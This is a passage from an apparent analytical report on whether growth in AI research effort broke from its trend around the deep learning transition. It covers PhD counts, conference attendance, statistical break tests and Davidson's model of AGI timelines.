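| Element AI, 2019 | Self-identified specialists | 36,524 |
| Zeki, 2025 | Authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China | 523,000 |

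Joining these estimates into a series gives absurd results. The field would have lost about 90% of its people in the months between Tencent's figure and Element AI's first, then grown 57% a year to reach Zeki's. Starting instead from the 2014 figure of 260,000 authors gives growth of 6.6% a year to the same end point.

About 42% of the US authors and inventors in Zeki's data have a PhD, so a definition that required one would cut the US total from 220,520 to about 93,000. In India, where only 19% have a PhD, the same rule would remove about four people in five. The effect would also change over time if the field hired more people without doctorates.

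### New PhDs

Degree counts have clearer definitions than talent estimates, and universities have kept them for longer. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, collects them in its yearly Taulbee Survey. The US government collects data from the graduates themselves in its Survey of Earned Doctorates. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), over 90% of graduates answer the government survey, while the Taulbee Survey has had an average response rate of 73% among US institutions.

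Stanford HAI uses the Taulbee data to count new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government.

| Year | Industry | Academia | All three sectors | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 154 | 66% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 123 | 63% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 201 | 67% |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 238 | 68% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 219 | 70% |
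| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

The number of graduates fell by 4% a year from 2010 to 2015, then rose by 15% a year until 2024. Because 2015 was the lowest year in the series, measuring from it overstates the later growth and makes the change in trend look sharper. The average rose from 142 graduates a year in 2010–2014 to 338 in 2020–2024, or by 9% a year, about the same rate as for AI papers in the AI Index.

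Deep learning should have affected PhD numbers only after a delay. A student inspired by AlexNet in late 2012 could have started a PhD in 2013 and graduated around 2018. The sudden rise in 2016 came too early to be explained by such students, because most of that year's graduates had started before AlexNet. Some may have changed their thesis topics partway through, and departments may have begun to classify more theses as AI. Chance also affects a count this small, which can easily vary by a dozen people from year to year.

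The number of new PhDs did not surge when the first students to start after AlexNet were due to graduate. It was 238 in 2018, 249 in 2019 and 219 in 2020, then doubled over the next four years. Most of the graduates of 2021–2024 would have started between about 2016 and 2019, which suggests that deep learning attracted many more doctoral students only after its commercial success was obvious. The pandemic may have exaggerated the contrast by delaying some graduations from 2020 to 2021.

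Part of the increase came from students who would probably have done a PhD in computer science anyway. At the 63 departments that answered every Computing Research Association survey from 2020 to 2025, computer science doctorates rose from 897 in 2020 to 1,164 in 2024, or 6.7% a year, while AI doctorates in Stanford HAI's series grew 19% a year. The two figures cover different groups of departments, but a gap that wide implies that AI took a larger share of doctoral students.

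The fixed group also avoids a problem that may affect the AI series. In earlier years, the association added up the totals of whichever departments responded, so a large department that responded one year but not the next could create a false rise or fall. With only about 150 AI graduates a year in the early 2010s, one or two such departments could have changed the trend noticeably.

### How many AI PhDs there are

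Stanford HAI's count of 442 new AI PhDs in 2024 is too low because it includes only graduates whose jobs are known. Departments did not know the type of job for 28% of all computing doctorates awarded by US universities in 2025. If that share rises or falls, the count can change even when the number of new AI PhDs does not.

Other sources give somewhat higher totals. Inside Higher Ed reports that 28% of new computing PhDs in one Taulbee Survey specialised in AI or machine learning. The same share of the 2,198 doctorates reported for 2025 would be about 615 people. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists 295 doctorates in artificial intelligence and 220 in data mining and machine learning for 2024, or 515 in total. It classifies machine learning under interdisciplinary sciences, so a count of computer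 science doctorates alone would miss it. Another 1,772 people earned doctorates listed only as "computer science", and many of them surely worked on machine learning too.

Temporary visa holders earned two thirds of those 515 degrees. A student who moves from China to California for a PhD raises the US count but may add nothing to the world total, because they could have done similar research at home. North American degree counts are therefore a weak guide to worldwide growth.

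Using a broader definition, Stanford HAI also reports about 6,000 US doctorates in 2024 in fields related to AI software, more than ten times the total under the narrower definition. The broader definition follows a White House classification that includes computer programming and applied mathematics. These graduates could move into AI research, but most probably do something else.

The government survey has a good response rate but is of little use for identifying a break in the trend, because the center introduced new field categories in 2021. The center warns in *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* that earlier data may not be comparable, so a series that crosses 2021 could show a jump caused only by the new categories.

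In the 63 departments, computer science doctorates reached a record 1,351 in 2025, up 16% in a year, but the number of new doctoral students fell from 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* attributes the rise in doctorates to the larger groups of students whom departments admitted in the early 2020s. Because intakes are now smaller, the number of graduates may start to fall within a few years. An analyst who relied on PhD counts alone would notice the slowdown in recruitment about as late as the surge that AlexNet caused.

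New PhDs are also a tiny share of the people entering the field. Of the new AI PhDs from North America in 2019, 249 are known to have taken jobs, while 46,097 new authors appeared on AI preprints that year. Even if the worldwide number of new PhDs were twenty times higher, they would be only about a tenth of the new authors. The rest were students who had not yet graduated, engineers, researchers from other fields, and established AI researchers who had not used arXiv before.

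### The move to industry

The share of new AI PhDs who went to industry rose from about half in 2010 to 77% in 2022, then fell to 65% in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the number who took industry jobs barely changed, while the number who took academic jobs nearly doubled. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. But in computing as a whole, the shift toward academia soon reversed. Among US graduates of the 63 departments, industry's share of known jobs rose from 54.8% in 2024 to 61.4% in 2025, and academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%.

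The long-term movement away from universities also appears in computing as a whole. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that 206 of the 391 new US computing PhDs with jobs lined up in 2004 were going to academic posts other than postdoctoral ones, compared with 378 of 1,372 in 2024. The share fell from 53% to 28%, although the number going to such posts nearly doubled.

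Researchers who join companies seem to publish far less than those who stay at universities. Industry hires about two thirds of new AI PhDs in North America, but according to Stanford HAI, it produced only 11.5% of AI papers with a known affiliation worldwide in 2024, and about a quarter of those from the United States. Some of these graduates build products instead of doing research, and others do research that their employers keep private.

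Companies also appear to have become more secretive. Industry papers among the year's 100 most cited AI publications fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, even as industry's share of notable new models grew. Paper and author counts would therefore leave out a growing part of the field's most important work.

Counts of research staff at the leading AI companies could fill this gap, but no consistent public series seems to exist, and companies differ in which jobs they class as research rather than engineering. Total employment would be a poor substitute because it includes salespeople, lawyers and customer support staff, whose numbers grow with revenue.

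### From papers to people

Since no direct count covers the whole field, analysts often have to estimate the number of researchers from the number of papers. The basic relationship is simple: papers equal researchers multiplied by papers per researcher. Most papers have several authors, however, so the calculation has to avoid counting the same paper once for each of them. If *R* researchers each put their names on *q* papers a year, and the average paper has *a* authors, the number of papers is

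*P* = *R* · *q* / *a*

and the number of researchers is therefore

*R* = *P* · *a* / *q*

The growth rate of *R* is roughly the growth rate of papers, plus that of authors per paper, minus that of papers per name. Growth in papers per name is the hardest of the three to measure, and it can greatly change the estimate.

If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year with three authors each, those papers list 3,000 author names. If each researcher appears on two papers, the field has 1,500 researchers. The table compares two possibilities if the number of papers then grows 20% a year for five years and the average number of authors per paper rises to 3.5.

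| | Start | Year 5, each name on two papers | Year 5, each name on four papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 2,488 | 2,488 |
| Authors per paper | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Researchers | 1,500 | 4,354 | 2,177 |
| Growth in researchers per year | | 24% | 8% |

If each researcher appears on no more papers than before, the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers, because papers have more authors. If each appears on twice as many, the number of researchers grows by only 8% a year. Researchers might appear on more papers because larger teams let each member contribute a little to many projects, because they divide the same work into more papers, or because AI systems do some of the work.

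The number of papers can also grow more slowly than the number of researchers if a larger share of researchers work for companies that publish little. Suppose a field has 500 university researchers who produce two papers each a year and 500 company researchers who produce one each, counting each paper once. Five years later, universities employ 600 researchers with the same output per person, and companies employ 1,000 who produce half a paper each. The number of papers a year has risen from 1,500 to 1,700, or 2.5% a year, while the number of researchers has grown 10% a year.

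For AI, this method can give only a range. The AI Index count of papers grew 8.8% a year from 2013 to 2024. If authors per paper rose 3% a year, as at general AI conferences, and the average researcher appeared on the same number of papers each year, the number of publishing researchers grew by about 12% a year. If instead the ratio of total papers to researchers rose 2.4% a year, as the figures of Tijssen and colleagues imply for university researchers in all fields, the number of AI researchers grew by about 6% a year.

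Element AI's figure of 10.8% for conference authors is near the top of this range, although it covers only three years and a selective group of conferences. Even the lower estimate is well above 3.3% a year, the rate at which the number of researchers in rich countries grew between 1995 and 2005. Muehlhauser and Sinick offered that rate as a very weak proxy for growth in AI. Neither estimate includes company researchers who don't publish. If their share of the field has grown, as the career choices of new PhDs suggest, the total number of researchers has grown faster than the number who publish.

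## Testing the series for a break

The four accounts of the deep learning transition each imply a different shape for research effort on a logarithmic scale. It could follow one straight line, become permanently steeper, step up once, or return to an earlier slope. Statistical tests can show whether a single straight line fits a series so badly that chance is an unlikely explanation. These tests need a long series that counts the same thing every year, which rules out most of the data on machine learning. NeurIPS attendance comes closest to meeting this requirement, with sixteen yearly figures from the organisers.

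### One line or two

If *y* is the count in year *t*, a log-linear fit is the line

ln *y* = *a* + *b* · *t* + *e*

where *a* sets the level, *b* is the slope and *e* is the error, meaning the gap between the line and the actual figure for that year. The analyst picks the *a* and *b* that make the sum of the squared errors, *S*, as small as possible. The growth rate is then e^*b* − 1, so a slope of 0.10 means 10.5% a year. Because the fit uses every year, one odd figure at the start or end distorts it less than it distorts an average calculated from the first and last years alone.

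Steady percentage growth is easy to mistake for acceleration when counts are not converted to logarithms. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts accepted papers at five leading AI conferences and finds that the total rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. It describes growth as moderate until 2021 and noticeably faster from 2022. But the number of papers grew 34% a year from 2017 to 2021 and 26% a year from 2021 to 2025. Measured from 2022, when the count was low, growth was 31% a year, still below the rate before 2021.

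The standard test for a break at a known date is the Chow test. The analyst fits one line to all *n* years and notes its squared error, *S*₀. Then the analyst fits one line to the years before the date and another to the years after it, with squared errors *S*₁ and *S*₂. The test statistic is

*F* = [(*S*₀ − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)]

where *k* is the number of values that each line needs, here two. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the squared error can only fall. *F* compares the size of that fall with the error that remains. For straight lines, the probability of getting an *F* this large when no break exists is

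*p* = (1 + 2*F*/*ν*)^(−*ν*/2), with *ν* = *n* − 4

By convention, a result is significant if *p* is below 5%.

A significant result does not show which of the four accounts is right. The two lines may differ in slope, in height or in both, so a one-time jump can produce as large an *F* as a permanent rise in the growth rate. The test also assumes that errors in different years are independent and that the analyst knew the break date before looking at the data.

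### Searching for the date

Sometimes the break date comes from outside the data. To test whether chatbots had changed scientific writing, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, fixed the break at 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. They fitted broken lines to the yearly frequency of 14,484 words in 2.5 million papers and found that 796 words had surged after that date. Their tests concern how authors write, not how many papers they produce. However, one of the few other breaks they found was in computer science, where the number of authors per team began growing faster in Asia. This makes it harder to estimate the number of researchers from the number of papers.

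AlexNet gives only a rough date for a break in research effort, because researchers could have taken anywhere from months to years to respond. An analyst can calculate *F* for every possible date and report the largest value, but testing more dates makes a high value more likely to occur by chance. The economist Christiano made this objection to earlier work on breaks in national income. The significance levels in that work made the evidence for a break look stronger than it was, because the researchers had picked the date after examining the data.

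The Quandt-Andrews test corrects for the search. It also takes the largest *F* over all candidate dates, but compares it with the values that the largest *F* tends to reach when there is no break, so its thresholds are much higher than those for a known date. Hansen's lecture notes *Structural Breaks* (2012) apply a version of the test to a model of US economic growth with seven coefficients. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72. The threshold would have been 18.5 if the date had been known in advance.

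Even the higher threshold can be too low, because it holds only for long series. When Hansen simulated data without a break for the same model, the probability of such a large statistic rose from 0.8% to 10.6%, so the break was no longer significant, even though the model used about fifty years of quarterly data. The published thresholds also assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the period. A time trend violates this assumption, so anyone who tests a growing series should simulate the thresholds.

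A search also estimates the date of the break, but often imprecisely. For the same model, one method put the break between 1979 and 1982 with 90% confidence, while another gave a range from 1981 to 2011. Hansen advises plotting the squared error against the break date. A sharp low point, rather than a broad valley, means that the data identify the date well. He also recommends leaving out dates in the first and last 15% of a series, where one of the two lines would be fitted to very few observations.

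The Bai-Perron method can detect several breaks. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the total squared error, then tests whether adding another break improves the fit enough. Each break in a straight line adds two coefficients and a date to estimate, so a short series soon has too few observations. Jason Hung tested countries' shares of AI papers in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, but decided against this method because 26 yearly observations were too few.

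### NeurIPS from 2010 to 2019

The table shows straight lines fitted to the logarithm of NeurIPS attendance, with a single split after 2013. The fits stop at 2019 because that year's meeting was the last before the pandemic.

| Years | Growth per year | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2019 | 30.5% | 0.1657 |
| 2010–2013 | 13.9% | 0.0028 |
| 2014–2019 | 36.7% | 0.0332 |

The Chow statistic is

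*F* = [(0.1657 − 0.0028 − 0.0332) / 2] / [(0.0028 + 0.0332) / 6] = 10.8

on 2 and 6 degrees of freedom, the numbers that divide the two parts of the formula. The 5% threshold is 5.1, and *p* is about 1%. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that attendance did not grow at one constant rate. The lines differ in height as well as slope. Extended by one year, the early line reaches about 2,220 people in 2014, while the later line starts at about 2,750, so the fit combines a step of 24% with faster growth.

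The baseline consists of only four meetings. The 95% confidence interval for growth before the split is about 5% to 24% a year, and leaving out 2010 raises the estimate from 14% to 17%. The 2011 figure may also be low because the meeting was held in Spain.

The choice of 2013 also came after a look at the figures. Here is *F* for every date that leaves at least two years on each side:

| Last year before the split | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
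|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | 8.3 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

A simple correction for the search is to divide the 5% by the number of dates considered. If the analyst considers only the five dates that leave at least three years on each side, the threshold rises from 5.1 to 10.9, which the split after 2012 just passes but the split after 2013 just misses. With all seven dates the threshold is 12.6, and no split passes. The correction is somewhat too strict, because neighbouring dates give similar results and are not really separate attempts. Still, the result is not solid, because it depends on whether the search covered five dates or seven. The values for 2012, 2013 and 2014 are also nearly equal, so the series cannot show whether faster growth began in 2013 or 2015.

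Correlated errors weaken the result further. A conference that draws an unusually large crowd one year will probably keep some of those people the next, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. Contaldi (2026), in a study of arXiv submissions called *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, adjusts for this by replacing the number of observations *n* with

*n* · (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between one period's error and the next. If *ρ* were 0.5, ten NeurIPS meetings would carry about as much information as three independent ones. Ten figures are too few to estimate *ρ* reliably.

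At the extreme, a surprise never fades, and each year's attendance grows from the previous year's actual figure with no tendency to return to a trend line. Such a series is hard to tell apart from one with a broken trend, and *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests for doing so among three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years. The right comparison for such a series is between yearly growth rates. Average growth at NeurIPS was 14% in 2011–2013 and 37% in 2014–2019, almost the same as in the fitted lines. But growth in the later years ranged from 8% to 53%, and with so much variation *p* is about 6%. The difference would not be significant even if the analyst had chosen 2013 in advance.

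The series can also be explained without a sudden change. A cubic curve fitted to the logarithms has a squared error of 0.0315, compared with 0.0359 for two straight lines split after 2013 and 0.0341 for two lines with the best split. The cubic and the pair of lines each have four coefficients. On the cubic curve, growth rises from about zero in 2010 to 40% in late 2015, then falls to 23% in 2019. A quadratic curve, whose growth rate changes by the same amount every year, fits worse, with an error of 0.0755. The data therefore support a fairly quick acceleration in the first half of the decade, but not a break at a particular date.

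### Adding 2020 to 2025

With six more years of data, *F* falls from 10.8 to 1.5, with *p* at 26%, so the break after 2013 is no longer statistically significant. One line through all sixteen figures gives growth of 24% a year, while separate lines give 14% up to 2013 and 21% afterward. The acceleration of the 2010s is still in the data, but a single line now covers the boom, the online peak of 2020, the fall that followed and the recovery, and it fits none of them well.

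The largest *F* in a search over all dates is 14.7, for a split after 2020. Growth was 33% a year before that split and 12% after it. The strongest single break in the full series is a slowdown during the pandemic, when the conference moved online and then back.

If the search allows two breaks and requires at least three years in each stretch, the best dates are after 2013 and after 2020.

| Years | Growth per year |
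|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 14% |
| 2014–2020 | 40% |
| 2021–2025 | 12% |

A one-time jump would produce this pattern. Adding the second break reduces the squared error from 0.334 to 0.127, which would be significant at the 1% level if the break dates had been known in advance. But the dates were chosen as part of the fit, which uses six coefficients and two dates to describe sixteen numbers.

The last growth rate also depends on whether the online meetings are included. Without the figures for 2020 and 2021, growth was 37% a year in 2014–2019 and 20% in 2022–2025. Adding the provisional 35,000 for 2026 raises the second rate to 24%. Both rates for the later period are slower than the boom but clearly faster than the 14% before it, which fits a partly lasting rise better than a return to the old rate. Tests are little help here because, as Hansen notes, searches of this kind have low power to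 detect breaks near the end of a series. If the surge of 2025 and 2026 is the start of another break, tests won't be able to detect it until several more meetings have taken place.

### Published tests

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the number of machine learning papers or researchers broke from its trend between 2010 and 2015. Several studies report breaks or changes of pace in related series, which are easy to mistake for breaks in the number of papers or researchers.

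Contaldi's study has the best data for a formal search for a break, with monthly counts of all arXiv submissions. A single line with seasonal adjustments, fitted from January 2010 to November 2022, gives growth of 9.0% a year, and a typical month lies within about 5% of the line. Contaldi looked for further breaks only after the pandemic and so did not test for one in 2012, but such a close fit makes a large change in the growth of total submissions unlikely. The fit is weaker evidence about machine learning, which was a small part of arXiv in the early 2010s.

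To locate later breaks, Contaldi tried every month and compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *n* · ln(*S*/*n*) + *q* · ln *n*

where *q* is the number of fitted values. A lower score is better, and each added value has to earn its place by reducing the error. One break after the pandemic lowered the score by 83, and a second lowered it by another 41. Adjusting for correlated errors shrank these improvements to 52 and 25, which is still ample. With about two hundred months of data, a break can survive a correction that would leave little of the NeurIPS result.

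Contaldi places the earlier break in mid-2022, though it is hard to separate from the recovery after the pandemic. Between January 2022 and November 2025, papers listed under computer science grew 24% a year and all others 8%. Contaldi attributes the faster growth of the total entirely to computer science and AI. AI research itself may not have sped up in 2022. The category figures begin that January, so there is no earlier rate for comparison, and the total would have accelerated even without such a change as its fastest-growing part became larger. Growth in cs.LG, the main machine learning category, was 17.7% a year over the period, far below the rates of the late 2010s.

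The later break falls between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after the release of AI models that can work through long tasks alone. Contaldi found it mostly outside computer science. Submissions in mathematics doubled within a year, and single-author papers rose sharply. Paper counts from 2026 onwards call for caution, because two thirds of the growth in mathematics came from an increase in distinct authors, who can hardly all be new mathematicians. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Submissions showed no visible drop in the first three weeks, but later tests will have to account for the limit.

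#### Breaks in national shares

Hung's break dates are the most accurate. For each country, Hung fitted a straight line to its yearly share of the world's AI papers from 2000 to 2025, tried every break year from 2004 to 2022 and kept the year with the largest *F*. Hung set the thresholds by simulating 200,000 series of the same length with no break.

| Country or bloc | Break year | *F* | Significance after the search |
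|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2012 | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| European Union | 2012 | 28.8 | 0.1% |
| United States | 2006 | 25.7 | 0.1% |
| India | 2012 | 11.4 | 1% |
| Japan | 2006 | 8.8 | 5% |

Searching for the break year matters most for Japan, whose break would have been significant at the 1% level if the year had been known in advance. Hung warns that correlation between years may inflate all of these statistics.

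Countries' shares of AI papers always add up to 100%, so they contain no information about the total. Three breaks in these shares in 2012, the year of AlexNet, therefore don't show that AI research changed worldwide. Suppose the world's output of AI papers grows at a steady 10% a year, while one country's share rises from 20% to 30% in five years. That country's output grows 19% a year and everyone else's grows 7%, so both shares have a break even though the total has none. Output could also double everywhere at once and leave every share unchanged.

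The three breaks are not independent evidence, because a rise in one country's share lowers the combined share of the others. China's rise began before its break in 2012. Its share went from 4.9% in 2000 to 28.7% in 2010, fell to 17.0% in 2015 and climbed to 35.9% in 2025. According to Hung, the 2012 break marks the end of the first expansion. If deep learning affected Chinese research effort, the effect would more plausibly appear in the second expansion, which began around 2016.

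#### A break in what researchers write about

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 in OpenAlex. Their paper, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, reports a break in 2017 in how unevenly keywords are used, not in the number of papers. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, was introduced that year. For each paper, the researchers picked the ten most distinctive keywords, counted how many papers shared each keyword that year, and calculated the Gini coefficient of these counts. The coefficient is zero if all keywords are equally common and approaches one if a few dominate. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years.

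A field could narrow in this way while growing at any speed. The result does show that, by this measure, the deep learning transition did not change computer science as a whole. Lu and colleagues state that the baseline stayed the same in 2012. Their curves are three-year rolling averages, which blur the date of a change, but hardly enough to shift it by five years.

Their data on careers bear more directly on research effort. They labelled each author each year as AI, systems or theory, depending on where the author published most, and recorded 918,862 switches between areas. Of these, 54% ended in AI. This supports the view that deep learning changed what researchers worked on more than how many there were. However, AI gained more people than it lost in every year of the data, so the movement began long before AlexNet. Their definition of AI is also broad. It includes topics such as QR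 codes, and it puts AI at 40% of computer science papers as early as 2017, a level the AI Index series reaches only in the 2020s. Some of the switches therefore probably changed an author's label more than the author's work.

Khanbayov and Kurban found much sharper breaks in topics within AI. At the five conferences they studied, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, less than 4% of the total. By 2025, 3,720 papers did, or 19%. The total number of papers grew at about the same rate over those three years as before. Evidently, a topic can come to make up a large share of a field's papers within three years without a comparable break in the field's size. According to the least dramatic account, this is what happened with deep learning.

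#### Eras fixed in advance

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, avoid the problem of searching the data for a break date by dividing the history of AI at technical milestones, such as ResNet, a 2015 network that made much deeper networks trainable. Their periods are a machine learning era from 1980 to 2014, a deep learning era from 2015 to 2022 and a generative era from 2023. They find that average monthly growth in the number of papers that use AI rose from each era to the next. The number of researchers who use AI followed the same pattern.

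These papers are in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science and mathematics, where people develop AI methods, to measure the use of AI as a tool. Of their 41.3 million papers, 310,957 (0.75%) used AI. As with the applied papers in ETO's count, growth here may have sped up because deep learning made the tools more useful, not because more people worked on machine learning itself.

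Comparing averages over fixed eras also cannot show when growth changed or whether the change was sudden. If the growth rate rises a little every year, each era will have a higher average than the one before, wherever the boundaries lie. An average over 1980–2014 combines the boom of the 1980s with the slower decades after it, so growth in the early 2010s could have been faster or slower than that average.

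### The indicators compared

Only the NeurIPS series has enough consistent yearly figures around 2012 for even a rough Chow test. For the other indicators, the evidence is a comparison of average growth rates before and after the transition, which does not measure how much of any difference is due to chance.

The result depends heavily on the length of the baseline. Growth accelerates in every series whose baseline begins in 2010, but all of these baselines cover five years or less. The longer baselines, shown in the table below, give different results.

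The rows of the table are not independent, because the same people write the papers, post the preprints and attend the conferences, and a change in arXiv habits or in a database's classifier affects several figures at once. The rise in AI's share of computer science, which has a long baseline, is the strongest evidence of an acceleration, but it is also the indicator that most clearly suggests researchers changed topics. The count of new PhDs is the weakest evidence, because the numbers are small and 2015 was the lowest year.

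| Indicator | Baseline period | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in databases, long averages | 1995–2010 | 8.4% | 8.8% (2010–2022) | Old exponential continues |
| AI papers in the 2024 AI Index | 2010–2015 | under 3% | 13% (2015–2022, journals only) | Return to an older, faster rate |
| AI's share of computer science papers | 1990–2013 | about 0% | 6% (2013–2024) | Old exponential continues, with more of the work on AI |
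| Computer science papers on arXiv | 2005–2012 | at least 33% | at most 23% (2012–2021) | No acceleration |
| AI preprints on arXiv | 1994–2013 | 15% or 28% | 47% (2013–2019), then 18% in cs.LG (2022–2025) | One-time jump |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2010–2013 | 14% | 37% (2014–2019), then 12% (2021–2025) or 20% (2022–2025) | One-time jump or a smaller permanent rise |
| ICML attendance | none | unknown | about 35% (2012–2019), then under 3% in person (2019–2025) | Cannot tell |
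| Accepted papers at five conferences | none | unknown | 30% (2017–2025) | Cannot tell |
| Authors at 21 conferences | none | unknown | 11% (2015–2018) | Cannot tell |
| New AI PhDs in North America | 2010–2015 | −4% | 15% (2015–2024) | Growth rate rises for good, on weak evidence |

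## What a break changes in forecasts based on research effort

The indicators are inconclusive about whether research effort broke from its trend, but the effect of a break on a forecast can still be estimated. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy uses research effort as an input to a model of AGI timing. In that model, faster growth in the number of researchers raises the chance of AGI, but a break in the 2010s raises it only modestly unless the faster growth lasts for decades.

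### Repeated trials with unknown odds

Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of producing AGI. The forecaster starts with a guess at *p* and lowers it after every failure. In the simplest version, a trial is one calendar year of AI research, counted from 1956.

The model generalises Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, which gives AGI a 1/66 chance in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036. The rule's early estimates are too high. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed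 that fast.

Davidson's more general rule is

*E*(*p*) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *E*(*p*) is the forecaster's current estimate of the chance that the next trial succeeds. *N* is the inverse of the first-trial probability, the chance given to the very first trial. The number of failures since the start date is *n*. The last term, *v*, is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds on to the first guess. Laplace's rule is the case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

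Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success. After 64 years without AGI, the yearly chance falls from 1/300 to 1/364. The change is small because 64 failures in a row are unsurprising when the chance of success each year is so low. If the number of virtual successes, *v*, is 0.5 instead, each failure counts double and the chance falls to 1/428.

When *v* is 1, the chance that at least one of the next *m* trials succeeds simplifies to

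*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

For the sixteen years from 2020 to 2036, this is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

The figure of 1/300 comes from comparisons with other projects. Davidson lists eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, after a median of 75 years. Another comparison uses AI Impacts' estimate that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson considers first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%. Epoch AI's widely read summary, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives the preferred first-trial probability as 4%. This appears to be a mix-up with the chance of AGI by 2036, since a first-trial probability of 4% would make that chance about 15%.

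### Why a trial can be 1% more research

A calendar year counts the same in this version whether a hundred people work on AI or a hundred thousand. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in all researcher-years so far. The definition follows from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L* · *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. Earlier progress makes further progress easier if the exponent *φ* is positive, and makes new ideas harder to find if it is negative.

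Davidson assumes that *φ* is below 1. In the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. With *φ* at 1 or more, the additional researchers should have made that rate rise. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A*^*φ* and adding up over time gives

*A* = *k* · *R*^(1/(1 − *φ*))

where *R* is the total number of researcher-years so far and *k* is a constant. Every 1% increase in *R* now raises *A* by the same percentage, however large *R* already is. If *φ* is 0.5, for example, the technology improves by about 2%.

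Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in technology (*A*) has the same chance of producing AGI, while acknowledging that this is not obvious. If equal absolute improvements had equal chances instead, each further 1% would be more likely to produce AGI than the one before. Davidson prefers equal percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires.

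If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *g*, the number of trials per year is constant:

ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.01)

This comes to 4.2 trials a year at 4.3% growth and 10.5 at 11%. Adding a thousand researchers therefore matters much more in a small field than in a large one.

Davidson also considered but rejected counting each researcher-year as a separate trial. In a growing field, this definition concentrates most of the probability in a short period, which is hard to justify given how little anyone knows about the difficulty of AGI. It would also leave the forecaster just as hopeful about the next year after a thousand years of failure. A recent boom in research would have mattered far more under this definition, because recent years always account for a large share of all researcher-years.

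### How growth enters the forecast

The first-trial probability of 1/300 applies to a calendar year, so Davidson has to convert it to apply to a 1% increase in effort. The conversion depends on how fast a typical research field grows. Davidson's main estimate is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. Davidson sets the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as it would with calendar years. A field that grows by 11% a year goes through 2.5 times as many trials each year as a typical field.

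The table shows Davidson's 2021 results for the chance of AGI by 2036, starting from the central value of 1/300. The last column assumes that a typical field grows by 8.6% a year, a rate near the top of the range for individual fields.

| Growth in AI researchers per year | Typical field grows 4.3% | Typical field grows 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (calendar years) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
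| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

These results depend on how fast AI grows compared with other fields, not on whether its own growth rate has changed. A field that had grown at a steady 11% a year since 1956 would get the whole increase from 4.2% to 7.9%.

Each further increase in the growth rate also raises the forecast by less. The table applies each rate to the past as well as the future, so a higher rate means more future trials but also more past failures. The chance by 2036 cannot exceed 20%, the figure from Laplace's rule, however high the rate.

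The growth rates for AI research in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year, even though the lowest and highest cover nearly the same years. Attendance at the largest conferences grew 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while AI publications grew 3% a year over the ten years to 2019, according to OECD data. In the same data, publications grew 9% a year from 1980 to 2019.

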